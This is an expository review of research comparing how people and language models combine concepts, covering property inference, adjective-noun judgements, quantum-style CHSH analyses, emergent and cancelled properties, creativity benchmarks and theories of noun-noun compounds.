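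*Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024) looks for the same pattern in four models with two to nine billion parameters. It compares the probabilities the models give to "Yes" and "No" after questions such as "Given that dogs are daxable, is it true that corgis are daxable?" "Daxable" is a made-up word, so the models can't remember the answer. For each measure of similarity, the paper uses 4,032 questions, half about true members of the category and half about non-members.

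The models answered correctly 79 to 90 per cent of the time, so they were sensitive to category membership. But the probability of "Yes" also rose with similarity. The correlation was 0.59 to 0.68 when the researchers measured similarity from people's choices of the odd one out among three objects, and 0.26 to 0.42 when they measured it from text. By the first measure, a bee is closer to the category of birds than a penguin is. This kind of similarity accounted for many of the wrong answers, both false "yes" and false "no".

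The researchers also searched the models' internal activity for the part that determines the answer. That part carried information about both membership and similarity, which were hard to separate. The models may therefore use both of the mechanisms that psychologists have treated as rivals.

By the argument from error, this is stronger evidence that models resemble people than a high score on COMPS would be, because a system that only followed logic would treat robins and penguins alike. But the researchers did not ask people the same questions, so we know that models and people are biased in the same direction, but not whether the bias is equally strong in both.

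### Is a fake reef still a reef?

An adjective can remove properties as well as add them. A counterfeit watch still tells the time, and most people consider it a watch. A counterfeit dollar bill looks like a dollar bill but has no value as money, and people hardly ever consider it a dollar bill. Judging such cases requires knowing which properties the adjective removes and which ones something must have for the noun to apply.

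Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, compared models with people on 798 adjective-noun pairs. Half of the twelve adjectives were like "fake", which linguists traditionally expect to take a thing out of the noun's category, and half were like "homemade", which usually leaves it there. In an earlier study by the same researchers, about twelve people had rated each pair, answering questions such as "Is a fake reef still a reef?" on a five-point scale from "Definitely not" to "Definitely yes". People agreed about many pairs but were divided about others, such as "fake crowd", which could mean paid actors or painted dummies.

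The pairs included 180 that never occur in C4, a large collection of web text. People often agreed about these too, so they must have had some way of working out the answer. The models' training data was not public, so C4 is only a stand-in for it, but most of these pairs were probably new to the models as well.

A first experiment used 28 pairs, each with two short stories that determined the answer, for example by making clear what kind of fake crowd it was. Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2 72B and Mixtral, the best models in the study, did about as well as people, and almost all models did equally well on new and common pairs.

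The main experiment had no stories and used all the pairs. Since people disagree, there is no single right answer, so Ross and colleagues compared the whole spread of answers. They took the model's probabilities for the five answers and calculated how far they were from the shares of people who gave each answer. Their measure was the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = H[(P + Q)/2] − [H(P) + H(Q)]/2

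P and Q are the two sets of shares, and H is entropy, which measures in bits how spread out a set of shares is. The divergence is zero if the two sets are identical and one if they have no answer in common. For example, if everyone answered "Definitely yes" and the model divided its probability equally between "Definitely yes" and "Probably yes", the divergence would be 0.31.

| | Adjectives like "fake" | Adjectives like "homemade" | All pairs |
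|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Mixtral | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Equal probability for all five answers | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.34 |

The best model, Llama 3 70B, came within 0.25 of the human answers on 75.3 per cent of the pairs, and did as well on new pairs as on common ones. Much of this success came from easy cases, such as whether a multicoloured flower is a flower. For adjectives like "fake", spreading probability equally over all five options would have matched people's answers better than the model did. It gave too much probability to "Definitely yes" and hardly any to "Unsure".

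Llama 3 70B did worst where an adjective that usually leaves something in its category takes it out. When people were asked whether a "homemade cat" is a cat, their answers were spread evenly from "Definitely not" to "Probably yes", presumably because some of them imagined a toy. The model put nearly all its probability on "Definitely yes", and the divergence was 1.00.

Ross and colleagues suspected that people disagree because they imagine different things. They therefore had Llama 3 70B write twelve stories about each pair and then answer the question for each story. Its stories about homemade cats included knitted and cardboard ones, and the divergence for that pair fell to 0.33, but the divergence for the whole set rose from 0.17 to 0.24. The model could produce unusual cases when it had to write stories, but the stories did not vary in the way people's interpretations do.

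### Could analogy explain the success?

Correct answers about new word pairs suggest that a model combines the words' meanings, but it might instead rely on similar pairs seen in training. Similarly, someone who has never thought about counterfeit scarves could infer that a counterfeit scarf is still a scarf because a counterfeit purse is still a purse and both are accessories.

Ross, Davidson and Kim (2025), in *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?*, built a program that works only by analogy. It stores people's ratings for the 279 most common adjective-noun pairs. For a new pair, it finds up to five stored pairs with similar words and predicts the new pair's ratings from theirs. On pairs that never occur in the C4 corpus, its lowest divergence from people's ratings was 0.25, compared with 0.17 for Llama 3 70B. The two also tended to fail on different pairs. The program's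 errors explained only 12 or 16 per cent of the variation in the model's errors (the paper gives both figures).

This comparison favours the language model, which was trained on far more than 279 pairs and could draw on much better analogies. The researchers acknowledge that their program may have had too few pairs to choose from, so they also asked 143 people to reason by analogy, using any phrases they liked. These participants found an analogy in 56 per cent of cases, and their answers were usually close to those of people who had not been told to use analogies.

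Homemade money was one of the exceptions. Most people don't consider it to be money, but those who compared it with something like homemade cookies tended to say that it was. The harder it was to find an analogy for a pair, the more the answers differed from those in the first study. People in that study probably didn't rely on analogy for these pairs, because they would have given different answers.

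The evidence that analogy is not enough is fairly good for people but weaker for models. Ross and colleagues say their results show that Llama 3 70B handles the interaction between adjective and noun better than their program does, but don't prove that the model combines meanings.

### The modifier effect and overextension

No published experiment seems to have directly tested a language model for either predicted effect, the modifier effect or overextension. The results of Rodriguez and colleagues come closest to the modifier effect, because their models were less likely to pass a property on to a category's less similar members. But a penguin, for example, is a familiar kind of bird with its own name, so it doesn't follow that a model would be less likely to attribute webbed feet to "baby Peruvian ducks" than to "ducks".

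Web text provides some indirect evidence for overextension. *The Pet-Fish problem on the World-Wide Web* (2010) describes an effect in web pages that resembles the guppy effect in people's ratings. Language models learn from text like this, so they could pick up the pattern. This doesn't establish whether they also overextend membership, as people do with chess.

### "The Animal Acts"

In *Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language*, Aerts, Aerts Arguëlles and colleagues (2025) gave language models another test first done with people. In the original experiment, 81 people chose good examples of the phrase "The Animal Acts", where the act is making a sound. Each question paired two animals with two sounds, and people chose one of the four combinations. In one question, the options were "The Horse Growls", "The Horse Whinnies", "The Bear Growls" and "The Bear Whinnies". The other questions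 replaced the horse and bear with a tiger and a cat, the growling and whinnying with snorting and meowing, or both.

The researchers scored the choices with the Clauser-Horne-Shimony-Holt (CHSH) inequality from physics. Horse, tiger, growls and snorts each count as +1, and bear, cat, whinnies and meows each count as −1. Each answer's score is the animal's number multiplied by the sound's, and E is the average score for one question.

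Suppose that everyone has a fixed preference in each of the four choices, whatever else is on offer. Call these preferences a (horse or bear), a′ (tiger or cat), b (growls or whinnies) and b′ (snorts or meows). Then for each person:

a′b′ + a′b + ab′ − ab = a′(b′ + b) + a(b′ − b)

If b and b′ are equal, the second bracket is zero and the first is 2 or −2. If they differ, it is the other way round. Each person's total is therefore 2 or −2, and the average over everyone must lie between these values:

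−2 ≤ E(a′, b′) + E(a′, b) + E(a, b′) − E(a, b) ≤ 2

Pairs of quantum particles can break this limit and reach about 2.83. Aerts and colleagues found that people and ChatGPT break it too. They gave ChatGPT two prompts, one that asked for imagination and originality and one that was neutral.

| Choices on offer | People | ChatGPT, imaginative prompt | ChatGPT, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse or bear, growls or whinnies | −0.778 | −0.802 | −0.852 |
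| Horse or bear, snorts or meows | 0.358 | 0.284 | 0.679 |
| Tiger or cat, growls or whinnies | 0.654 | 0.235 | 0.556 |
| Tiger or cat, snorts or meows | 0.630 | 0.926 | 1.000 |
| CHSH total | 2.42 | 2.25 | 3.09 |

Google's Gemini scored 2.12 with the imaginative prompt and 4, the highest possible total, with the neutral one. Both models also scored 4 when the researchers led them through the questions in conversation. One of the figures for ChatGPT is doubtful. The published answers to the neutral prompt include 22 per cent for a whinnying cat, but the total of 3.09 is correct only if that percentage is for a growling cat.

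Aerts and colleagues conclude that concepts combine in a quantum-like way in both people and models. Physicists call particles that break the limit entangled, meaning they can't be described separately. Aerts and colleagues argue that "Animal" and "Acts" are entangled in a similar sense, because each word behaves differently in the phrase than alone.

### Do the results need a quantum explanation?

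Dzhafarov, Zhang and Kujala (2015), in *Is there contextuality in behavioral and social systems?*, had already objected to this reading of the human data. The limit of 2 applies only if the choice of sound does not depend on which animals are offered, but in the data it did. People chose growling 31 per cent of the time when the animals were a horse and a bear, and 86 per cent when they were a tiger and a cat. These are marginal probabilities, the probabilities of one choice regardless of the other. If they shift between questions, that shift is enough to explain a total above 2.

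To correct for this, Dzhafarov and colleagues subtract the shifts from the excess over 2:

ΔC = CHSH − 2 − (sum of the four shifts)

Each choice has one shift, measured on the scale from −1 to +1. The shift for growling is 2 × (0.864 − 0.308), or about 1.11. Only a positive ΔC would show something that shifting preferences cannot explain. For the human data, subtracting the total shift of 3.78 from the excess of 0.42 gives a ΔC of −3.36. The same formula gives about −3.5 for ChatGPT with the imaginative prompt. Neither paper contains this ChatGPT calculation. ChatGPT's share of growling rose from 48 per cent with the horse and bear to 100 per cent with the tiger and cat.

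*On Contextuality in Behavioral Data* (2015) shows that the limit is easy to break when such shifts are allowed. For example, two devices with two settings each will total 4 if one always outputs 1 and the other outputs −1 for one combination of settings and 1 for the rest. Gemini's 4 can have an equally simple source. Anyone who always chooses a sensible sentence, such as "The Horse Whinnies", "The Horse Snorts", "The Tiger Growls" and "The Cat Meows", will also score 4.

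In *Quantum and Concept Combination, Entangled Measurements and Prototype Theory*, Aerts (2013) replies to an earlier version of the objection. He argues that physicists worry about shifting marginals because they seem to allow faster-than-light signals. A person's choice raises no such problem because it is a real process that takes time. His example is two vessels joined by a tube and holding 20 litres of water between them. If people siphon water from both vessels, one siphon collects more than ten litres and the other less. If someone at one vessel only takes a spoonful to check that the water is clear, the siphon at the other always collects more than ten. This system also scores 4, and its marginals shift, because the two vessels form a connected whole.

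On this view, shifting marginals are a sign of more entanglement, in the measurements as well as in the concepts. The group defends the same position in *Quantum entanglement in physical and cognitive systems* (2019). In *Turing Video-based Cognitive Tests to Handle Entangled Concepts* (2024), they call a violation of both conditions the default situation, but accept that distinguishing the different kinds of entanglement requires checking for signalling. In the 2025 paper, they add that their claim is about how meaning is organised, not about influences across space.

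The reply makes the position consistent, but the result becomes much less surprising. Connected vessels of water are an ordinary physical system, and if they count as entangled, so will many other things. Hampton, who commented on the group's models of overextension, saw no conflict between their mathematics and his composite prototypes, but he wanted them to link the numbers in the equations to properties that people attribute to the concepts. The CHSH total isn't linked to such properties either. Both sides can agree that people and models choose sounds to suit the animals, which requires only knowledge about animals.

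The total is also a poor measure of how closely a model resembles people. Aerts and colleagues average the totals from the two prompts, getting 2.67 for ChatGPT and 3.06 for Gemini, and call these consistent with the human total of 2.42. But Gemini's total went from 2.12 to 4 when the prompt changed, and 81 answers from one model are not a sample of 81 individuals. The individual choices differ more than the totals do. With the imaginative prompt, ChatGPT chose "The Cat Growls" 38 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent for people. Another 9 per cent of people chose "The Tiger Whinnies", which ChatGPT never chose.

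## Where do properties come from that neither part has?

People already associate meowing with cats, so they don't need a new property to make sense of "The Cat Meows". Other phrases have emergent properties. For example, an empty store loses money, although most stores and most empty things don't.

This example comes from an experiment that Gregory Murphy published in 1988, which Lake and Murphy (2020) describe in *Word meaning in minds and machines*. Murphy wrote 18 adjective-noun phrases and paired each with a property he expected to be emergent. Some people rated how typical the property was of the phrase, and others rated how typical it was of the adjective or the noun alone. In 15 of the 18 cases, the property got its highest rating for the whole phrase. People associated stickiness with dirty bowls more than with bowls or dirty things, and being baked in a pie with sliced apples more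 than with apples or sliced things. Murphy picked the phrases for this purpose, so the result doesn't measure how common emergent properties are.

Properties that neither part has seem to be rare in ordinary combinations. Hampton (1996), in *Emergent Attributes in Combined Concepts*, looked for them in his 1987 data on phrases such as "pets that are also birds". He counted a property as emergent if people rated it important for the combination but unimportant for both parts. Only 3 of 174 properties met this criterion in both word orders: being small and living in cages for pet birds, and having spectators for sports that are games. Another 8 met it in one order only.

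Stranger combinations produce many more emergent properties. Hampton asked people to imagine nine kinds of impossible object, such as a piece of furniture that is also a fruit. The 19 people whose answers he used gave about 170 emergent properties, compared with about 220 that belonged to one of the parts. Their fruit furniture grew slowly in a flower pot, and their bird that was also a kitchen utensil had a serrated beak and ate kitchen rubbish. Hampton sorted these answers informally, and describing an imaginary object is a different task from rating a list of properties, but the difference is too large for the method alone to explain.

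### Memory, knowledge and conflict

Some emergent properties come from memory. People know that pet birds can talk, for example, because they have come across parrots. Hampton calls this extensional feedback, meaning that the phrase reminds people of real examples, which they then describe. He doesn't consider this creative, because it breaks what the psychologist Lance Rips called the "No Peeking Principle". Most of the emergent properties in the 1987 data seem to have come from memory.

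People can infer these properties from background knowledge, even without remembering an example. Stores make money by selling to customers, and an empty store has no customers, so it loses money. Someone who had never heard of a failing store could work this out through causal reasoning.

People also invent properties to resolve a conflict between the parts. A pet skunk would stink up the house, so they may suppose that a vet has operated on it. In a 1990 study that Hampton recounts, people accounted for a Harvard-educated carpenter by describing the person as a college drop-out, someone disillusioned with business, or a maker of very fine furniture.

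The same conflict can lead people to different solutions. Fruit rots and furniture lasts. To combine them, some of Hampton's participants imagined a fruit that hardly decays, others imagined furniture that needs regular replacement, and others left the fruit growing on its vine in the living room. One person said that a lampshade that is also a book would catch fire, and another said it was fire-resistant.

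Conflict doesn't always lead to new properties either. In another study from 1990, people rated combinations such as "feminist bank teller" on 15 personality scales. When the parts clashed, 33 per cent of the ratings fell outside the range of the ratings for the parts, compared with 23 per cent when the parts fitted together. But when Sarah Hampson asked people what someone both thorough and haphazard would do, she found no emergent behaviours, for this or any other pair of traits. Hampton suggests that people see traits as causes of behaviour, so they will invent a trait to explain an odd life but rarely invent behaviour to explain an odd pair of traits.

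The same property can come from memory or from reasoning. Someone who had never seen a pet bird could still work out that it lives in a cage, because otherwise it might fly away. It is therefore hard to tell whether a correct answer was remembered or inferred, especially when it comes from a language model trained on many descriptions of caged birds.

### Why adding up the parts fails

A composite prototype cannot contain a property that is on neither part's list. We might try to avoid this by giving every property at least a small score for every word and adding the scores up. Let m be the modifier's contribution to the score for "loses money" and n the noun's:

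s(empty stores) = m(empty) + n(stores)

s(crowded stores) = m(crowded) + n(stores)

s(empty stores) − s(crowded stores) = m(empty) − m(crowded)

The noun no longer appears in the last line, so changing "crowded" to "empty" would have to make losing money more likely by the same amount for beaches as for stores. Averaging has the same problem, since it only divides everything by two.

Earlier language software often combined words by adding their vectors, which sometimes works. The sum of "Vietnam" and "capital" is close to "Hanoi". But Lake and Murphy point out that an ocean wave is a wave of the ocean, whereas an ocean view is a view from which one can see the ocean, and it is hard to see how adding the same "ocean" vector could produce both meanings. Some later models turned each adjective into a matrix that multiplies the noun's vector, so the adjective's effect depends on the noun. Lake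 and Murphy doubt that this is enough for properties that depend on background knowledge, such as the empty store's losses.

Transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, don't have this limitation. In principle they can combine two words in almost any way, so only experiments can show whether they have learned to combine them as people do.

### What should happen to a peeled apple?

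The human findings suggest testing whether a model treats "red" as a property of a peeled apple, although none of these psychologists proposed this test for AI. "Red" and "apple" often occur together, and nothing about the word "peeled" suggests a different colour, so a model that relies on association should keep "red". A model that can use its knowledge of the world should drop "red", because peeling removes the red skin, and add "white", the colour of the flesh.

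Comparing several fruits and vegetables would be a better test than using one phrase, because the model's training data may include descriptions of peeled apples. Peeling changes the colour of an apple or a banana but leaves a carrot orange, and washing doesn't change the colour of any of them. A model that had learned only that peeled things lose their colour would get the colour of a peeled carrot wrong.

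Hampton's results also suggest that a model with human-like concepts should give few emergent properties to sports that are games and many to furniture that is fruit. Its ways of combining furniture and fruit should also vary from one attempt to the next, as people's did.

### GPT-2 and the empty store

Lake and Murphy gave Murphy's 15 successful items to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. For each property, they compared how probable the same words were after five openings. For "lose money", the openings were "Empty stores", "Crowded stores", "Stores", "Regular stores" and "Empty things". Because the scored words stayed the same, their length and frequency couldn't affect the comparison. GPT-2 passed an item if the property was most probable after the phrase that people had rated highest.

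The model passed 7 of the 15, compared with about three expected from guessing. It gave "are cooked in a pie" the highest probability after "Sliced apples", but it gave a higher probability to regular stores losing money than to empty ones doing so, and to new saws being rusty than to ancient ones. Two of its passes, "Russian novels are written in Russian" and "Green bicycles are painted green", may only reflect repeated words. Adding a sentence of context, such as one saying that people buy most products in stores, did not change the total.

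These results are now mainly of historical interest because GPT-2 was tiny by current standards, but the method is still useful. Lake and Murphy chose it partly because earlier tests had compared whole phrases for similarity. A model can pass those tests without combining the meanings of the words, because phrases made of similar words usually have similar meanings.

### CCPT

In 2023, BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, included 103 multiple-choice questions about emergent properties. Some of the wrong answers were properties of the parts, which a model that relied on association might choose. But the questions didn't cover cancelled properties, and they only tested whether a model could recognise a good answer, which is easier than producing one.

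*Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?* introduced CCPT, a much larger dataset of 12,315 combinations of a phrase, a property and a property type. It contains 2,501 emergent properties, 1,613 cancelled ones and 8,201 "component" properties, which the phrase inherits from a part. The classification follows Ken Springer and Gregory Murphy, who in 1992 timed people's judgements about phrases like "peeled apple".

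The researchers took most of the phrases from comparisons, such as a description of an economy "as unstable as an apple on a toothpick". The resulting phrases were unusual. On average, their two words occurred together in books about half as often as chance would predict, whereas the two-word entries in ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, occurred together about 55 times as often as chance. GPT-4o-mini extracted candidate properties, and people then classified them. These people often disagreed about which properties were emergent, with agreement of 0.31 on a scale where zero is chance and one is perfect.

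CCPT has three tasks. In property induction, the model reads a phrase and names an emergent or cancelled property. In phrase completion, it reads a noun and a property and must supply a modifier that makes the property emerge. For "apple" and "unappetizing", a good answer is "brown apple", because brown things aren't generally unappetizing. "Burned banknote" is a bad answer for "useless", because "burned" already suggests uselessness. In type prediction, the model reads a phrase and a property and chooses the type.

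For the first two tasks, GPT-4o rated how strongly the property applied to the phrase, the head and the modifier, and the researchers calculated two scores from these ratings, R:

Emergence = max{R(phrase) − max[R(head), R(modifier)], 0}

Cancellation = max{max[R(head), R(modifier)] − R(phrase), 0}

Suppose "unstable" is rated 90 for an apple on a toothpick, 10 for an apple and 30 for a toothpick. The emergence score is 90 − 30, or 60. "Delicious" might be rated 80 for both the phrase and the apple, so its emergence score would be zero. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.85, so the scores are a reasonable substitute for human judgement.

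| | Naming an emergent property | Naming a cancelled property | Completing a phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.6 | 50.3 | 21.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 40.2 | 52.7 | 24.5 |
| GPT-4o | 40.8 | 55.5 | 20.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.6 | 59.8 | 24.2 |
| o1-mini | 42.1 | 61.3 | 24.5 |
| o1 | 43.5 | 68.4 | 32.6 |
| Students | 49.2 | 58.6 | 38.0 |
| The dataset's own answers | 58.4 | 69.5 | 59.9 |

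OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, did almost as well as the dataset's own answers on cancelled properties and clearly better than the students. But it was hardly better than the other models at naming emergent properties. This may be because a cancelled property is already on the list for one of the parts, so the model only has to detect that it no longer applies, whereas an emergent property is on neither part's list and has to come from somewhere else.

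The researchers attribute the models' low emergence scores to a tendency to choose properties that already apply to one of the parts. This fits GPT-4o, whose supposedly emergent properties had an average rating of 44 for the more closely related part, compared with 38 for the students' properties. But o1's average was only 37. It scored low because its properties suited the phrase less well than the students' did, averaging 80 against 85. In phrase completion, all the models, including o1, tended to choose modifiers that have the property on their own, such as "burned".

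### How good is the human comparison?

Only five students supplied the human answers. They were native English speakers from one campus, one to three of them completed each test sheet, and the researchers reported the best result. The models' scores are averages over repeated runs, so the comparison favours the students. When the researchers took the best of five answers from o1, it scored 60.9, 78.9 and 49.7, well above the students on all three measures. The students' lead on emergent properties may therefore be weak evidence about people in general.

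In a smaller check on 30 items per task, people did the rating instead of GPT-4o. By their ratings, GPT-4o scored below the students on all three measures, including cancellation (43.9 against 52.6). Whether people or models score higher on cancelled properties therefore depends on the model and perhaps on who does the rating.

The human baseline for type prediction was better because it came from crowdworkers who had not helped build the dataset. Their majority answer was right 81 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for GPT-4o. GPT-4o recognised 90 per cent of the emergent properties, but it also called 60 per cent of the component properties emergent, so overusing that answer accounted for much of its success.

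The same task provides the closest check on the peeled apple prediction. GPT-4o chose an answer implying that a phrase had a property in 97 per cent of cases where the phrase had inherited it from one of its parts, and still did so in 29 per cent of cases where the combination had cancelled it. A model that relied only on association would have treated the two cases much more alike, so GPT-4o was sensitive to what the modifier does.

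### Knowledge that a model has but doesn't use

The researchers also tried to improve the answers with a method based on spreading activation, a theory of memory in which thinking of one concept makes related ones easier to retrieve. Given "peeled" and "apple", the program collects related concepts from the language model, from ConceptNet or from both. It discards those only weakly related to the original pair and repeats the process up to five times. The model is then given the remaining concepts when it answers.

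With ConceptNet, GPT-4o's score rose from 40.8 to 45.8 for emergent properties, from 55.5 to 63.3 for cancelled ones and from 20.4 to 26.9 for phrase completion. Discarding irrelevant concepts mattered most for cancelled properties, where the score was only 55.6 without this step. The paper's abstract reports an improvement on all the generative tasks, but Qwen2.5's phrase completion scores were lower with the method (22.4 to 24.2) than without it (24.5).

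GPT-4o also improved when it generated all the related concepts itself, reaching 43.8, 60.8 and 25.5. It must already have had some of the relevant knowledge without applying it to the phrase. Asking it to think step by step helped less, so the gain didn't come only from writing more before answering. The contrast between association and world knowledge is too simple for these models, because a model can have the knowledge and still answer by association.

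### Blending a whale with a mattress

CCPT tested models from 2024. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested 35 newer and older models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Its benchmark, KOMBINE, pairs things with no obvious connection, so it resembles Hampton's impossible objects more than Murphy's empty stores.

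In the analogy task, a model describes two things with matching chains of facts and uses the match to invent something. Claude Fable 5 matched a whale's skin, which hosts barnacles that feed on plankton, with a mattress cover, which hosts dust mites that feed on flakes of skin. People use vacuum cleaners to remove the mites, so the model invented a drone that removes barnacles from whales.

In the blending task, the model first has to find an abstract description that fits both things, which Schapiro and colleagues call a generic space. It then describes a new concept that combines them and has at least one emergent property. Claude Opus 4.5 combined the economist Adam Smith with bacteria into a "market colony", whose members coordinate through local signals and whose rules of exchange evolve.

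On average, the models produced a valid analogy 53.4 per cent of the time and a valid blend 43.4 per cent of the time. The difficulty was finding the generic space, a description that fits both concepts. Schapiro and colleagues call this an "abstraction bottleneck". For photosynthesis and bread, Claude Fable 5.1 suggested a porous carbohydrate structure whose air pockets come from living gas exchange, which is true of bread but not of photosynthesis. When a model did find a description that fitted both, it then described a coherent concept 97.1 per cent of the time.

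They suggest, but didn't test, that analogies are easier because one of the two things already supplies the structure, while a blend needs a new description that covers both. The scoring may also contribute to the gap, because an analogy is valid if its facts are true and its relations match, while a blend is valid if a panel of three language models accepts the generic space. One of the researchers rated 60 of the analogies and blends without seeing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with its majority on 66 per cent of the judgements.

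Some of the strongest models don't show the gap. GPT-5.6 Sol produced valid blends 83 per cent of the time and valid analogies 70 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro's figures were 83 and 60 per cent. GPT-6 Astra did about equally well on both, with 73 and 77 per cent. Each figure is based on only about 30 pairs, but it would still be wrong to conclude that current models in general find blends harder.

The 75 people who took the same test did much worse, producing valid blends 12.8 per cent of the time and valid analogies 32.9 per cent of the time, with skipped questions counted as failures. The generic space was probably the obstacle, because Hampton's participants were inventive when they didn't have to state what a bird and a kitchen utensil have in common in the abstract. They noticed that a sharp beak could open cans and worked from there.

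The models' blends also resembled one another. For 37 per cent of blends, another model's blend of the same pair shared at least two nearly identical properties, compared with 3 per cent of inventions based on analogies. Given opera and documentary film, for instance, one model invented "testimony opera" and another "docu-opera", and both inventions used archive footage. People's blends may vary more, since Hampton's participants disagreed even about whether the lampshade book would burn. But Schapiro and colleagues don't report how often people's blends overlapped, so we can't yet say that the models' blends are less varied.

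## How do people and language models interpret two nouns side by side?

English speakers often combine concepts by putting one noun in front of another, but the grammar gives listeners little help in working out how the two are related. Wisniewski and Gentner point out that a flower man sells flowers, whereas a flower painting depicts them. Adjectives are easier to interpret, because an adjective like "green" changes the same property of most things it describes. In a 1990 study by Gregory Murphy, people understood "pleasant punishment" faster than "bear punishment".

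### What is a robin snake?

A robin snake could be a snake that eats robins (a relational interpretation), a snake with a red breast (a property interpretation) or an animal that is part robin and part snake (a hybrid).

In studies by Edward Wisniewski and his colleagues, people gave one meaning for each new phrase. Typically, 30 to 50 per cent of the meanings were relational, 30 to 50 per cent were property interpretations, and at most 10 per cent were hybrids, according to *Polysemy in Conceptual Combination* (Costello and Keane, 1997).

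In Costello and Keane's experiment, 19 students in Dublin gave as many plausible meanings as they could for 24 new phrases, such as "bed pencil" and "river chair". Of their 1,019 answers, 46 per cent were relational, 33 per cent were property interpretations and only three answers were hybrids. Another 15 per cent named something that already exists, such as a pencil case for "bed pencil".

The exact shares depend on the phrases and instructions used, but in all these studies people used relations and properties often and hybrids rarely. We would expect the same of a language model with human-like concepts, though this is an inference from the human data.

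### Comparing the concepts

Wisniewski's dual-process theory holds that people have two separate ways to interpret two-noun phrases. They reach a relational interpretation by filling a slot in the head concept. The concept of a snake, for example, has a slot for what the snake eats, and "robin" can fill it, so a robin snake can be a snake that eats robins. People reach a property interpretation by aligning the two concepts, which means matching their dimensions and looking for differences. Elephants and birds both have a size, but elephants are big, so an elephant bird is a big bird.

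Wisniewski and Bradley Love tested this theory in 1998 with ambiguous phrases such as "spear chisel" and "ant vegetable". People first read ten other phrases that allowed only one kind of interpretation. These phrases influenced how people interpreted the ambiguous ones, which suggests that both strategies were available to them.

The theory also predicts that similar nouns are easier to align. Two animals, for example, have more dimensions in common than an animal and a suitcase. *Asymmetric Underlying Mechanisms of Relation-Based and Property-Based Noun–Noun Conceptual Combination* (2021) describes research on the theory in which people reached property interpretations faster than relational ones when the nouns were very similar. But in other experiments, the share of property interpretations depended on whether a noun had a very noticeable property, and did not correlate with how similar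 people considered the nouns. Those experiments never paired a natural thing with a manufactured one, so the range of similarity may have been too narrow to show an effect.

Wisniewski also found that people build a new version of a property to fit the head noun, rather than simply copying it from the other concept. A fork spoon, for example, needs prongs short enough for the spoon to hold soup. The robin snake needs even more adjustment, because it isn't clear which part of a snake is its breast. A person might imagine a red patch just below the snake's head, without the robin's feathers.

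### Relations that compete

In 1997, Christina Gagné and Edward Shoben proposed a rival theory called CARIN, short for "competition among relations in nominals". In this theory, people link nouns using a small set of general relations, such as "made of", "for", "about" and "during", and remember how often each modifier has occurred with each relation. This would let them find a likely relation before thinking about either concept in detail.

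Maguire, Maguire and Cater describe the experiment behind the theory in *The Influence of Interactional Semantic Patterns on the Interpretation of Noun–Noun Compounds*. People decided as quickly as they could whether phrases made sense. "Plastic toy" and "plastic equipment" both use "made of", the usual relation for "plastic", while "plastic crisis" uses "about", which is rare for it. People were faster and more accurate when the relation was common for the modifier, but how common it was for the head made no detectable difference.

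Gagné and Shoben expressed the competition as a number, the strength ratio:

strength ratio = e^(−ap) / [e^(−ap) + e^(−p₁) + e^(−p₂) + e^(−p₃)]

Here p is the share of the modifier's past uses that had the relation that fits the phrase, and p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares for the three most common competing relations. The constant a sets how heavily the fitting relation is weighted relative to the competing ones. Despite the name, a higher ratio predicts a slower response.

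Suppose that "mountain" has meant "located in the mountains" in 80 per cent of its past uses and "about mountains" in 10 per cent, and that two other relations account for 5 per cent each. Let a be 10. These numbers are invented for the example. For "mountain bird", which needs the location relation, the ratio is:

e^(−8) / [e^(−8) + e^(−0.1) + e^(−0.05) + e^(−0.05)] ≈ 0.0001

For "mountain magazine", which needs "about", it is:

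e^(−1) / [e^(−1) + e^(−0.8) + e^(−0.05) + e^(−0.05)] ≈ 0.135

People should therefore understand "mountain bird" faster. The ratio depends mostly on how common the needed relation is and only slightly on its rivals, even though the theory is named for competition. For example, if the other 90 per cent of uses were divided equally among three relations, the ratio for "mountain magazine" would be 0.142 instead of 0.135.

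The head must also affect the interpretation, or people would use the same relation for "mountain" in every phrase. Gagné later proposed that people try the modifier's relations in order of frequency and use the head to check whether each one is plausible. For "mountain planet", they would first try "located in", reject it because planets are too large to be in mountains, and move on to the next relation. In this theory, people turn to a property interpretation, which uses the relation "is like", only when no other relation works.

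### Does the modifier lead?

Maguire and colleagues tested whether a modifier's history has the same effect with every head. They gave 24 students phrases that paired each of 20 modifiers with three different heads, mixed with nonsense phrases.

| Relation needed | Example | Average response time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The modifier's usual relation | Leather saddle | 1.44 seconds | 79% |
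| An unusual one, where the head rules out the usual one | Leather smell | 1.37 seconds | 90% |
| An unusual one, where the head allows the usual one | Leather needle | 1.57 seconds | 65% |

CARIN predicts that "leather saddle" is the easiest and that "leather needle" and "leather smell" are equally hard. But people found phrases like "leather smell" easier than phrases like "leather needle". The usual relation, "made of", can mislead people about "leather needle" because a needle could be made of leather, but a smell can't be made of anything. People even responded slightly faster on average to phrases like "leather smell" than to phrases like "leather saddle", but that difference was not reliable across phrases.

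Maguire and colleagues concluded that people know which relations usually link two kinds of concept. In a collection of English texts, they had found that 91 per cent of phrases joining an area and an animal, such as "desert rodent", had the relation "located in", and 89 per cent of phrases joining a time period and an event had the relation "during". On this view, someone can understand "desert rodent" quickly without remembering much about how people use the word "desert".

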